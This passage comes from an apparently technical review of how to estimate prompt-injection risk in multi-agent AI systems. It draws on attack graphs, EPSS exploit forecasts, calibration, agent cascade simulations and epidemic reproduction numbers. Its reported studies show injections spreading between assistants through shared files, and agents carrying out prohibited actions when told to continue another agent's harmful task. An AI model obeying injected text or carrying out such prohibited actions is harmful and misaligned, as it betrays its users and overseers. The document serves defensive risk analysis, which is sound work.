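The method did worse with more data. Its confidence limit allows for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but not for the gap between 39.2% and 33.0%, which comes from the model's assumption and stays the same. The limit was sometimes low enough to be right by accident when the sample was small, but it was too high when the sample was large. When the researchers drew data from the Gaussian model itself, the limits were right 94% to 96% of the time, so the calculation was sound. The limits from linear programming were valid in all 1,600 simulations.

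That experiment concerned overestimated reliability. For an attack that needs all three steps, the danger is underestimating its success rate. The true rate could be 46.5%, while a fitted model would give an estimate close to 39.2% with an ever smaller margin of error.

A simpler model can still be useful if the analyst tries a range of values for the dependence rather than assuming one. Tunctürk and colleagues use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction γ of the most reliable component's failures come from a cause that makes every component fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent. In the invoice example, where each agent obeys 10% of the time, the model gives the following probabilities that both obey.

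| Share of failures with a common cause (γ) | P(both) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.100 |

Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the independence product is too low by almost half.

An analyst who can identify the common cause can give it its own node in the attack graph. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a group of three reviewers that fails when at least two of them fail. In normal conditions, the group failed about 1% of the time or less. With a fault in something all three relied on, such as retrieved documents or a tool, it failed between about 83% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the kind of fault. Once the fault was present, though, the reviewers' failures were close to independent. When the fault was in what they observed, for example, two of them failed together 88.4% of the time,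 and the product of their separate failure rates was 88.8%. This is probably because the simulation draws each reviewer's errors separately, so it doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way.

A corrupted document store is easy to draw as a node in the attack graph, and a tester can measure each agent's prompt-injection rate with and without the corruption. A weakness in a shared model is harder to represent because nobody can list in advance the texts that will trigger it. One approach is to give every agent the same attack texts and record each result. For any two agents, the share of texts that succeed against both then replaces the product of their separate rates, which assumes that the agents fail independently.

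## Network attack graphs checked against real attacks

Only a comparison with real attacks can show whether a risk estimate is right, though statistical bounds can narrow it. Researchers have made more such comparisons for computer networks than for agents, but few test a whole attack graph. In the most direct test, the graph was wrong about which machines attackers could reach, so better probabilities would not have helped. Forecasts for individual software flaws have a much better record, but they predict a different event from the one used in an attack graph.

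### Predicted and actual break-ins

In 2015, Teodor Sommestad and Fredrik Sandström published a test of MulVAL, the attack graph tool that ATAG extends. The test used the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in all. MulVAL computed which machines an attacker could compromise from the findings of a vulnerability scanner, a program that looks for known flaws. Two teams of attackers spent two days trying to break in.

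The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times their success rate on the machines it had classed as possible targets.

The low rate on possible targets could be a matter of probability, because the attackers may have run out of time or preferred other machines. The 29% is a reachability error, so better edge rates could not have corrected it. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blamed the scanner's mistakes and how MulVAL interpreted information about flaws. One exercise with two teams can't establish a general error rate, but it shows that errors in the facts fed into a graph can make its predictions wrong even when the logic is sound.

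In an earlier study, *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) tested scores instead of reachability, using logs from an international cyber defence exercise with over 100 participants. They calculated 18 security metrics from CVSS severity ratings, which attack graph researchers often convert into probabilities, and compared the metrics with the time attackers needed in 34 successful attacks. CVSS data alone did not accurately predict that time. Metrics that used more of the data did better, and those based only on a system's most severe flaw looked less promising. This is mild evidence against judging a system by its worst flaw alone.

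However, all 34 attacks succeeded, and testing probabilities requires failed attacks too, so the study can't show whether the metrics distinguish compromised machines from those that withstood attack.

Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with real attacks, because a tool could make the same mistakes as the experts. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a student thesis, used a Turing test to evaluate a probabilistic modelling tool on an industrial control system. A tool does well in this test if judges can't tell its assessments from a human expert's.

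### How often exploits work

An attack graph needs the probability that an exploit succeeds once the attacker tries it. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has measured this in a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines that researchers can attack safely. For the 2020 paper *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe scanned 1,179 machines and matched the flaws they found with exploits from Metasploit, a popular collection of attack programs. They restored each machine to a known state before each attempt, checked that the attacker could reach it, and simulated the user's clicks where an exploit needed them.

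Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, whereas the lowest probability in Singhal and Ou's conversion table, for the flaws that are hardest to exploit, is 20%.

| Exploit | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server flaw from 2008 (MS08-067) | 53 | 40 | 75% |
| Firefox browser flaw (WebIDL injection) | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| EternalBlue (MS17-010) | 236 | 33 | 14% |
| Windows server flaw from 2006 (MS06-040) | 232 | 5 | 2% |

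Success rates varied widely around the average, and 157 of the 194 exploits tested never worked. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) estimates an exploit's probability of success by dividing its severity score by ten. In its example network, one path crosses three machines with scores of 3.5, 9.3 and 4.4, so the path's probability is 0.35 × 0.93 × 0.44, or 14%. The same path would have a probability of 0.003% if all three exploits had the average success rate from the cyber range, and 42% if all three were as reliable as the 2008 Windows exploit.

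The 3.2% success rate is probably too low for a skilled attacker. Holm and Rodhe left most settings at their defaults, as automated attack tools do. When an exploit couldn't select the right software version automatically, they tried every version and counted each attempt. Some failures may also involve flaws that the scanner reported by mistake, so the rate could mix spurious edges with real edges that are hard to cross.

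Results depend on the attacker at least as much as they do in prompt-injection tests. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran automated attack programs in a cyber range for 1,700 hours. A program called Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, while Caldera compromised 7% and Infection Monkey none. Caldera and Infection Monkey did worse partly because they found only 27% and 23% of the machines. An attack graph with one fixed probability for each flaw could not have predicted all these results.

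### Severity is a poor guide to exploitation

Attackers choose which flaws to exploit, and severity scores are a poor guide to their choices. Holm and Rodhe describe a study by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci that compared patching policies by the share of exploited flaws they would have fixed. Patching by severity reduced risk by about 4%, no better than picking flaws at random. Patching flaws with a published demonstration exploit reduced it by up to 45%, and patching flaws included in exploit kits sold to criminals reduced it by up to 80%.

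Severity predicts attacks slightly better in more recent data. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) reports that flaws with a severity of 7 or higher made up 50.7% of all scored flaws and 74.6% of those that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days. Attackers therefore tried to exploit about 6% of the severe flaws, almost three times the rate of about 2% for the rest. Dividing a severe flaw's score by ten, however, would give a probability of at least 0.7.

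These percentages give the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world, but an attack graph needs the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the 6% is not a corrected version of the 0.7. The severity score measures neither the chance of an attempt nor the chance that it succeeds.

### Forecasts fitted to observed attacks

That comparison came from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit each publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. Security companies and a non-profit foundation supplied records from intrusion detectors and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. The records covered 6.4 million flaw-date combinations. A machine-learning model related them to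 1,477 features of the flaws, such as the vendor, the flaw's age, mentions on social media and whether anyone had published exploit code.

The researchers trained the final model on data through October 2022, made forecasts for 1 December, and counted attempts over the next 30 days. Attack graphs have rarely been tested with forecasts that precede the outcomes.

The ranking's score is the share of top-ranked flaws that attackers tried to exploit, averaged over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all flaws that attackers tried to exploit, about 0.04 that month (almost 8,000 out of 192,000). EPSS scored 0.78, while CVSS severity scored 0.05, barely better than chance.

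The fifth and latest version of EPSS was released on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, against 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for a random guess. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.78 from 2022, because the months differ and the fourth version widened the definition of exploitation to include malware activity. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* points out that the probabilities depend on the exploitation activity in the training data. A flaw's probability can therefore change because the developers added a sensor, even if attackers don't change their behavior.

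Outsiders can download the scores but can't fully repeat the developers' tests. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the underlying data, model and source code are not public.

### Calibration plots and the Brier score

A good ranking doesn't guarantee good probabilities. Doubling every EPSS score below 0.5 would keep those flaws in the same order, but the scores would no longer match how often the flaws are exploited.

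A calibration plot shows whether forecasts match outcomes. The analyst groups similar forecasts and plots the share of each group's events that happened against the group's average forecast. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) explains that points on the diagonal mean, for example, that attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with a 20% forecast. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecasts were too high.

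The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. In this invented example, attackers exploit 5 of 100 obscure flaws and 40 of 100 popular ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast for obscure flaws | Forecast for popular flaws | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 40% | 0.144 |
| Ben | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.174 |
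| Cleo | 10% | 80% | 0.225 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, because 22.5% of the 200 flaws were exploited, but Ana's forecasts are more useful. Cleo ranks the flaws exactly as Ana does but has the worst score, because her forecasts are twice as high as they should be.

The third version of EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low", and its calibration plot stayed close to the diagonal. Almost any cautious forecast gets a low Brier score when events are rare, so comparing EPSS with a simple baseline is more informative than the score alone. Giving every flaw that month's average of about 4% would have scored 0.040. The EPSS score was about 60% lower, which is impressive. Plain accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. Holm and Rodhe's best model predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether an exploit would work on a machine, but always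 predicting failure would have been at least 96% accurate.

Neither check is sensitive enough for the small probabilities in a well-defended system. Suppose an analyst forecasts 0.1% for a step that succeeds 1% of the time. On a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, the point appears to lie on the diagonal, and the mistake raises the Brier score only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. If a route has three such steps, the forecast for the whole route is 1,000 times too low. Catching this error would take a plot with logarithmic axes and enough attacks to see some successes in the group with the lowest forecasts.

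### NIST's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities

Good short-term forecasts can also give wrong results when an analyst combines them over time. EPSS scores cover only 30 days, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that extending them to 365 days raised them considerably. The median score among the paper's 113 flaws was 0.03. If that score stayed constant and the months were independent, the probability over a year would be 31%.

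Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose a metric that looks backwards in a similar way. LEV, as they call it, is the probability that someone has already exploited a flaw at some point since EPSS first scored it:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁ × EPSS₁) × (1 − w₂ × EPSS₂) × ...

Each EPSS value is the score on the first day of a 30-day window. The weight w is the window's length in days divided by 30, so it equals 1 for every window except possibly the last. Apart from the weights, this is the formula for the probability of at least one success in repeated attempts, with each window counted as one attempt.

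In the white paper's example, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in had 20 successive scores, none higher than 0.16 and most near 0.05. Multiplying the 20 probabilities of no exploitation gives 0.30, so the flaw's LEV is 0.70.

The derivation starts from the chain rule, which doesn't require the months to be independent. The chance of no exploitation over the whole period is the chance of none in the first month, times the chance of none in the second given none in the first, and so on. Mell and Spring then replace each conditional chance with 1 minus the month's EPSS score. That is valid if the score is the probability of exploitation for a flaw that nobody has exploited so far. They consider this assumption reasonable because EPSS doesn't use its records of past exploitation as an input. They add that the scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, and conclude that LEV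 is a lower bound.

This last step is doubtful. The chain rule needs probabilities only for flaws with no exploitation so far, so errors in the scores of other flaws don't matter. A model that doesn't use exploitation history gives exploited and unexploited flaws the same average score, which is too high for the unexploited ones. Suppose that a model can't distinguish between 100 flaws, and that attackers exploit the same five every month and never the rest. A score of 0.05 for each flaw is perfectly calibrated every month. After a year, the formula gives each flaw a LEV of 46%, although attackers have exploited only 5% of them.

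Real attackers mostly returned to the same flaws month after month. Jacobs and colleagues recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 different flaws over six and a half years, and attackers tried almost 8,000 of them in December 2022 alone.

Other features of the data reduce or offset the overestimate. The third version of EPSS does use some history, since one input is whether a flaw appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Many early scores are missing for older flaws, which lowers LEV. Still, the totals suggest that LEV may be too high. Summed over all 273,979 listed flaws, LEV implies that attackers have exploited 14.6%, while the sensors behind EPSS had recorded attempts against 6.4% of flaws by the end of 2022. Mell and Spring attribute some of the high total to less accurate early versions of EPSS. For flaws published since the third version appeared, LEV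 implies only 1.5%, partly because attackers have had less time to exploit them.

In the white paper, Mell and Spring state that LEV's margin of error is unknown. Measuring it requires data on when attackers first exploited each flaw, and NIST was looking for companies willing to share it. They list mistaken assumptions of independence and badly calibrated EPSS scores among the possible sources of error. They also warn against using LEV in place of the government catalogue, because a list of all flaws with a LEV above 0.1 would include at most 60% of the catalogue's entries.

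The same problem affects routes through an agent system, but there it makes the estimate too low. Suppose a developer forecasts a 20% attack success rate at each of two hops in 100 deployments, and attacks cross each hop in exactly 20 of them. Both forecasts are calibrated, so checking each hop separately would not reveal an error. But if the same 20 deployments fail at both hops, attacks succeed end to end in 20% of deployments, while the product of the forecasts is 4%.

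### An attempt somewhere and a success here

Even a perfect EPSS score is very different from the probability that an attack succeeds against one company, because EPSS's records include every attempt, even those that failed or were aimed at targets without the flaw. An attack graph for a particular company needs estimates of how likely attackers are to try the exploit there and how likely it is to work.

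A flaw's EPSS score can be far higher than the chance that a given organisation will be attacked through it. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that, of all known exploited flaws, half never appeared in attacks on more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one organisation in ten. If a flaw from the rarer half has an EPSS score of 0.50, the chance that a randomly chosen organisation sees an attempt in the next month is at most 0.50 × 0.0002, or 0.01%. A company that exposes the affected software to the internet would face a higher risk, but an edge rate of 0.50 would almost certainly still be far too high.

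Jacobs and colleagues blur this distinction when they suggest combining scores to find the probability that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a laptop or in a whole company. The result would be the probability that someone tries to exploit at least one of those flaws anywhere, which could happen without the laptop ever being attacked.

Local conditions can also rule out an exploit. Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues (2023), in *Gotta Catch 'em All*, adjust severity scores for the environment where the software runs. In their example, an industrial controller has five listed flaws. They give two of them no weight because neither affects a function the controller uses. One of the two also needs local access, which the assumed attacker doesn't have. An attack graph should leave out the edges for those two flaws. The paper doesn't test the adjusted scores against attacks, so it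 gives a reason to check local conditions but no evidence that the adjusted scores are right.

An equivalent of EPSS for agents would estimate the probability that a given kind of injection appears in e-mails or web pages anywhere in the next month. This would help estimate the exposure part of an edge rate, but not the compliance part.

### Outcome records for agents

EPSS can learn from past exploitation because a software flaw has a public identifier, stays the same until someone patches it, and often leaves a recognisable pattern in network traffic. An injection has none of these properties. An attacker can reword it endlessly, and the developer may replace the model within months. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors mostly match known patterns, so they can't detect an exploit if nobody has written a pattern for it. Sensors for injected text would miss far more, so they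 would have to record what the agent did as well as what it read.

A useful record of attacks on agents would cover every known hostile text that entered the system, including those the agent never read. A public list of successful attacks would not be enough, because it would leave out the failures. For each text, the record would give the model version, the safeguards in use, the hops the attack crossed and whether the harm occurred. Researchers could then calculate exposure rates, conditional rates and the end-to-end rate from the same attacks.

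Companies could collect such records with decoy agents, which are honeypots with realistic tools but worthless data. Because decoys would attract real attackers, companies could observe the methods and persistence that researchers have to guess in a laboratory. They would learn less about attackers who choose their victims carefully, since those attackers might recognise a decoy or never find it.

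A single system would rarely be attacked often enough to test its estimate well. If the estimate for the earlier research agent were 3.2%, and 32 of 1,000 independent attacks succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would still run from 2.3% to 4.5%. EPSS avoids this problem by making about 200,000 forecasts at once and checking them in groups. Developers could similarly pool forecasts from many agent systems, if they recorded each forecast before the attacks began. But the same text could compromise a hundred systems running on one model, so they would provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated systems.

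To test a 30-day forecast, the record would also need the date the injected text arrived and the date of the harmful action, not just the date of the report. An instruction planted in an agent's memory could stay there for weeks before it causes harm, and the company might discover the harm weeks after that. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares CVSS and EPSS against later additions to the US government's catalogue, similarly cautions that the date a flaw enters the catalogue doesn't show when exploitation began.

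## Cascades among 1,000 agents predicted from tests of one agent

Researchers can test a prediction about a whole system without waiting for attackers if the predicted event is harmless. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how often a single agent shares a social media post, predicted how far the post would spread among 1,000 agents, and compared the predictions with cascades in which a model made every decision. The comparison tests whether a calculation from separately measured rates matches what happens, but the posts were ordinary opinions, so it doesn't provide a prompt-injection rate.

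### The sharing experiment

Every agent ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and was prompted to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The agent saw a post and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, such as 2 out of 10, and answered yes or no. The four posts were single sentences stating that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

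At the start of a cascade, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, called the seed, had already shared the post. In each round, the program asked each agent that had not shared the post whether to do so, but only if more of that agent's contacts had shared it since its last decision. Agents that agreed remained sharers, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two were random, with averages of two and five contacts per agent. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had many more. They ran 100 cascades for each post and network at up to 12 seed sizes.

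They tested the single agent separately, with 200 queries for each combination of number of contacts and number of those contacts who had shared, up to 155 contacts. The fraction of yes answers is the conditional probability that an agent shares at one decision, given how many of its contacts have shared.

### Monte Carlo simulation and mean-field theory

Monte Carlo simulation is the more direct way to turn these rates into a prediction. It runs the same cascade on the same networks but draws a random number each time to decide whether an agent shares. If the measured rate for 3 sharers among 5 contacts is 0.6, an agent in that position shares with probability 0.6. Baumann and Starnini averaged 500 such cascades for each of 25 seed sizes.

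Mean-field theory uses equations for the average agent instead. They first have to allow for repeated decisions. An agent with three sharing contacts has had up to three chances to share, so

P(has shared) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃),

where f₁ is the measured rate with one sharer, f₂ the rate with two, and f₃ the rate with three. With invented rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.25. This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with a separate rate for each. It doesn't overestimate here, as it did for repeated injections, because each decision is a separate query, and two agents that see the same post and the same numbers are identical.

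The equations then have to find q, the probability that a given contact has shared. This depends on the contact's own contacts, so q appears on both sides. Suppose that every agent has three contacts, the seed is 10% of agents, and the probability that an agent has shared is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 when one, two or three of its contacts have. Each contact has two other contacts, which gives

q = 0.10 + 0.90 × (2q(1 − q) × 0.2 + q² × 0.6).

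Starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 0.10, 0.138, 0.153 and eventually 0.164. At q = 0.164, an agent outside the seed shares with probability 0.11, so the cascade reaches about 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11, or 20%, of the agents. If agents respond more strongly, a slightly larger seed can make the low solution disappear and the predicted cascade jump to most of the network. Baumann and Starnini call the seed at which a cascade reaches half the agents the tipping seed.

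The equations assume that the network has few short loops and that well-connected agents don't cluster together. Agents on a team often share contacts, which creates short loops. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't need these assumptions, so it would suit such teams better.

### Two of ten contacts and twenty of a hundred

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Both cases are 20% of contacts, so a single sharing rate for that fraction would be wrong for at least one of them.

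The number of sharers alone also isn't enough to predict an agent's probability of sharing. That probability reached one half when about 6 or 7 of 20 contacts had shared, but with 152 contacts it reached one half only after about 12 to 18 had.

The choice of post affected the probability of sharing most when an agent had few contacts. With one sharer among three contacts, the probability that an agent shared was 0.82 for the gun post, 0.23 for the police post, and 0.20 and 0.02 for the two migration posts. Averaging these into one rate of 0.32 would create the dependence problem of the Eckhardt-Lee model, which measuring each post separately avoids. If two agents in this position receive the same randomly chosen post, both share it 19% of the time, but multiplying the average rates gives 10%.

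These results also show a limit of the formula for alternative routes. If each contact who had shared were an independent route with a 1% chance of persuading the agent, ten of them would have about a 10% chance, but the measured probability was close to 1 when all of an agent's contacts had shared. The agents responded to agreement among their contacts. A planner might similarly obey an injected instruction more readily when three agents repeat it, and tests with one compromised sender at a time would miss this.

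### Predictions with and without the number of contacts

With the full set of measured rates, both methods reproduced most of the cascades closely. On the hub network, the observed tipping seeds ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% across the four posts, and mean-field theory predicted 4.4% to 13.3%. On the random network with five contacts per agent, the observed range was 5.9% to 20.6%, and the predicted range was 5.8% to 21.1%.

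Baumann and Starnini then repeated the predictions with simpler responses that ignored how many contacts an agent had. The table gives the average difference in final cascade size between these predictions and those made with the full rates, across all 12 combinations of post and network.

| Response given to every agent | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average over all numbers of contacts, each counted once | 14.0 |
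| Average weighted by how many agents have each number | 9.0 |
| Average weighted by how often a link leads to such an agent | 7.6 |
| Response of an agent with 155 contacts, matched by fraction of sharers | 34 |
| Response of an agent with 155 contacts, matched by number of sharers | 45 |

The unweighted average fails badly on the hub network because it gives 94% of the weight to agents with ten or more contacts, who are only 11% of the population. These agents are persuaded by a smaller fraction of sharers among their contacts, so the average makes the population look easier to persuade than it is. It predicts that a seed of at most 1% would tip the network. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average errs in the opposite direction and misses a cascade that grows from a seed of 1.6% to about 73% of the agents.

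Knowing the network doesn't give a standard correction for the error. Baumann and Starnini divided each error by a measure of how strongly the response depended on the number of contacts, but the results still differed between posts by a factor of about two.

The full rates gave less accurate predictions for the police post, which spread at somewhat smaller seeds than predicted. On both random networks, the observed cascades were closer to the prediction from the unweighted average. Sampling error may be part of the reason. Every predicted cascade uses the same 200-query estimates, so running more cascades doesn't average out errors in those estimates, and small errors matter most near a tipping point.

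Measuring in context took about two million queries per post, mostly because of the hubs. A live cascade on the hub network needs at most about 6,000 decisions, so the same number of queries could have run over 300 live cascades. The measurement saves queries only when someone wants predictions for many networks or seeds. It takes far fewer queries if no agent has many contacts. No agent in the random networks had more than 18, and covering every combination up to 18 takes 171 × 200 = 34,200 queries.

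### From posts to injections

Baumann and Starnini point out that close agreement is expected when agents base their decisions only on what the prompt shows them and the measurement records all of it. Real agents also respond to their memories, their instructions and who sent a message. They can also rewrite an injection, whereas these posts never changed. The results come from one model, one prompt and four posts.

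A more recent model passed a similar but smaller check in a simulated stock market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recorded how models respond to a market-moving headline and used a table of those answers to simulate trading agents. GPT-5.6 Luna then made the decisions live for ten simulated minutes. With either method, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400. Ten runs are too few to detect a modest error, but this was a harder test than a fixed prompt because the live agents also had to react to prices that their own sales had moved.

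The same simulations show that a collective outcome can be sensitive to individual rates. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities reduced the share that sold after the headline from 100% to 67%. With 200 agents, the share of runs in which the market crashed fell from 93% to 4%, but with 400 agents it still crashed in every run.

Tests of one agent can account for its memory if that memory is short. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that try to agree on a word and remember their last five interactions. The simulation used response rates that earlier researchers had extracted for every possible memory state. An agent with months of notes has far too many possible states to measure them all.

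Passaro and colleagues also found that the attacker's position matters. On the network with the most pronounced hubs, agents committed to a rival word could overturn the established one if they made up 3% of the population and occupied the hubs. They had to make up 16% if placed at random and 35% if placed in the least connected positions. A risk estimate that averages over starting points could therefore be far too low if the attacker can choose where to start.

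### The reproduction number

The chance that an injection crosses one hop, as measured in OpenClaw, doesn't determine how many agents it will reach. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. R₀ is its value when everyone else is still susceptible. By the usual rule, an outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if R₀ is below 1.

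*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates R for injections in shared files from 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned files. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps averaged 0.4 to 0.9, because fewer clean assistants remained.

R therefore has to be measured at the start of an outbreak. The 12 runs infected 318 of the 360 assistants, including 32 that held the original files. At most 286 infections could have come from other assistants, so each infected assistant infected at most about 0.90 others on average. Calculating R from all the infections would give this value, which is below 1 and implies that the injection can't spread, even though it reached 88% of the assistants.

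The spread was also very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Chance would produce some of this unevenness, since about 41% would infect nobody even if all assistants were equally infectious and infected an average of 0.90 others. But one assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others. Without it, that model's early R would fall from 2.1 to 1.4.

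The assistants that spread the most infections were those whose files had the most readers. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and these infections and the ones they led to made up 22 of the run's 30. A poisoned file can also infect later readers even if the first one resists. In another run, the first assistant to read a poisoned file wasn't infected, but three others read it later, and they and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the 28 infections. An attack graph should therefore give widely shared files their own nodes.

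The researchers inferred who infected whom from the timing of reads, and each model had only three runs. They designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. The values of R depend partly on that design, so they don't predict spread in an ordinary company.

### Outbreaks with the same average

After the SARS epidemic, in which some people infected unusually many others, *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) pointed out that an average R₀ can hide large differences in infectiousness. Suppose that every infected agent in one system infects either one or two others, with equal probability, while in another system nine out of ten infected agents infect nobody and the tenth infects 15. R₀ is 1.5 in both. In a large population, the injection always spreads in the first system but has only about a 6% chance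 of growing into a large outbreak in the second, where it usually stops with the first agent.

That chance comes from an equation for s, the probability that the outbreak started by one agent dies out. Every agent it infects must start an outbreak that also dies out, so in the second system

s = 0.9 + 0.1 × s¹⁵.

The smallest solution is about 0.94, so an attacker who can infect ten unrelated agents would succeed at least once about 47% of the time, even though R₀ hasn't changed.

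When spread is uneven, large outbreaks can also occur with R₀ below the usual threshold of 1, according to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*. Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007) likewise show in *Theory versus Data* that the average number of secondary infections isn't necessarily an epidemic threshold.

An average can also mislead in the other direction when agents run on two different models. Suppose each infected agent on model A infects two agents on model B, and each infected agent on model B infects an average of 0.3 agents on model A. Averaging the two rates gives 1.15, which suggests growth. But each infected A agent leads to an average of only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 new infected A agents two hops later, so the outbreak dies out. The calculation therefore has to include a separate rate for each direction of spread between models.

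### Why R₀ has to come from the deployment

If all agents are alike, R₀ is the number of others an infected agent contacts before it recovers, multiplied by the probability that each contact adopts and passes on the unsafe behaviour. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, warn against estimating R₀ from a benchmark that tests a single step. If 40% of contacts adopt and pass on the behaviour, R₀ is 0.8 when an infected agent contacts two others and 1.2 when it contacts three. An outbreak affects five agents on average, including the first, when R₀ is 0.8, but could reach much of a large population when R₀ is 1.2.

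Their own benchmark measures only part of the adoption rate, because it tests whether agents carry out a harmful behaviour but not whether they then pass it on. They gave agents the record of another agent's unfinished, harmful task and told them to continue. Across four model services, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. An agent might also pass the behaviour on without acting on it, as some OpenClaw agents did when security settings blocked the harmful command.

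The number of contacts is hard to know in advance. Wu and colleagues started two test environments for a coding agent, using the software's default settings, and found that one could read data from the other over a shared network, although the two were meant to be separate. A list of the agents' tasks would not have included that contact. Recovery also matters, because an infected agent that is shut down sooner has fewer chances to spread the behaviour.

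Wu and colleagues say that estimating the probability of an outbreak requires measuring four things in the same deployment: how often unsafe behaviour starts, which agents make contact, how often agents pass the behaviour on, and how quickly they recover. Multiplying a contact count from one system by an adoption rate from another gives a number that doesn't clearly apply to either system.

### Estimating risk from completed runs

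Records of completed runs could supply some of these measurements. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents IE-Prop, a method that estimates how likely each agent in a finished run is to be wrong. It learns from runs with known answers, using signs of each agent's uncertainty and the text of its exchanges with earlier agents.

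An agent that receives a message may correct an error in it or introduce a new one. IE-Prop therefore estimates two effects for each exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk. Older methods, like the formula for alternative attack routes, assume that a less reliable sender can only raise the receiver's risk.

The effects are added to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. Suppose an agent has an estimated 20% risk of being wrong based on its own output, which is −1.39 in log-odds. The exchange adds 2 if the sender is wrong and subtracts 1 if it is right. If the sender has an 80% risk, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and the receiver's risk rises to 50%. The correct method, which calculates the receiver's risk separately for each case and then takes the weighted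 average, gives 54%. IE-Prop averages the effects first despite this error, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional sender. The receiver's estimate then becomes an input for the next agent.

Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on question-answering teams of four agents running small Qwen3 models. They measured its AUROC, which is how often it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a method that examined only the final agent's text and uncertainty. In teams that worked in sequence, carrying risk estimates forward from earlier agents raised the score slightly, from 0.631 to 0.655. An older contamination method did better in some tests with the largest of the three models.

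IE-Prop needs the receiver's output, so it can't estimate a system's risk before the system is used, though it can help decide which completed runs to check or repeat. Its data also include only ordinary errors, and an attacker could write an injection that leaves the exchange looking normal. Training a version for attacks would require runs with known injections. Its evaluation scores measure ranking, so even good scores wouldn't show that the risk estimates are well calibrated.
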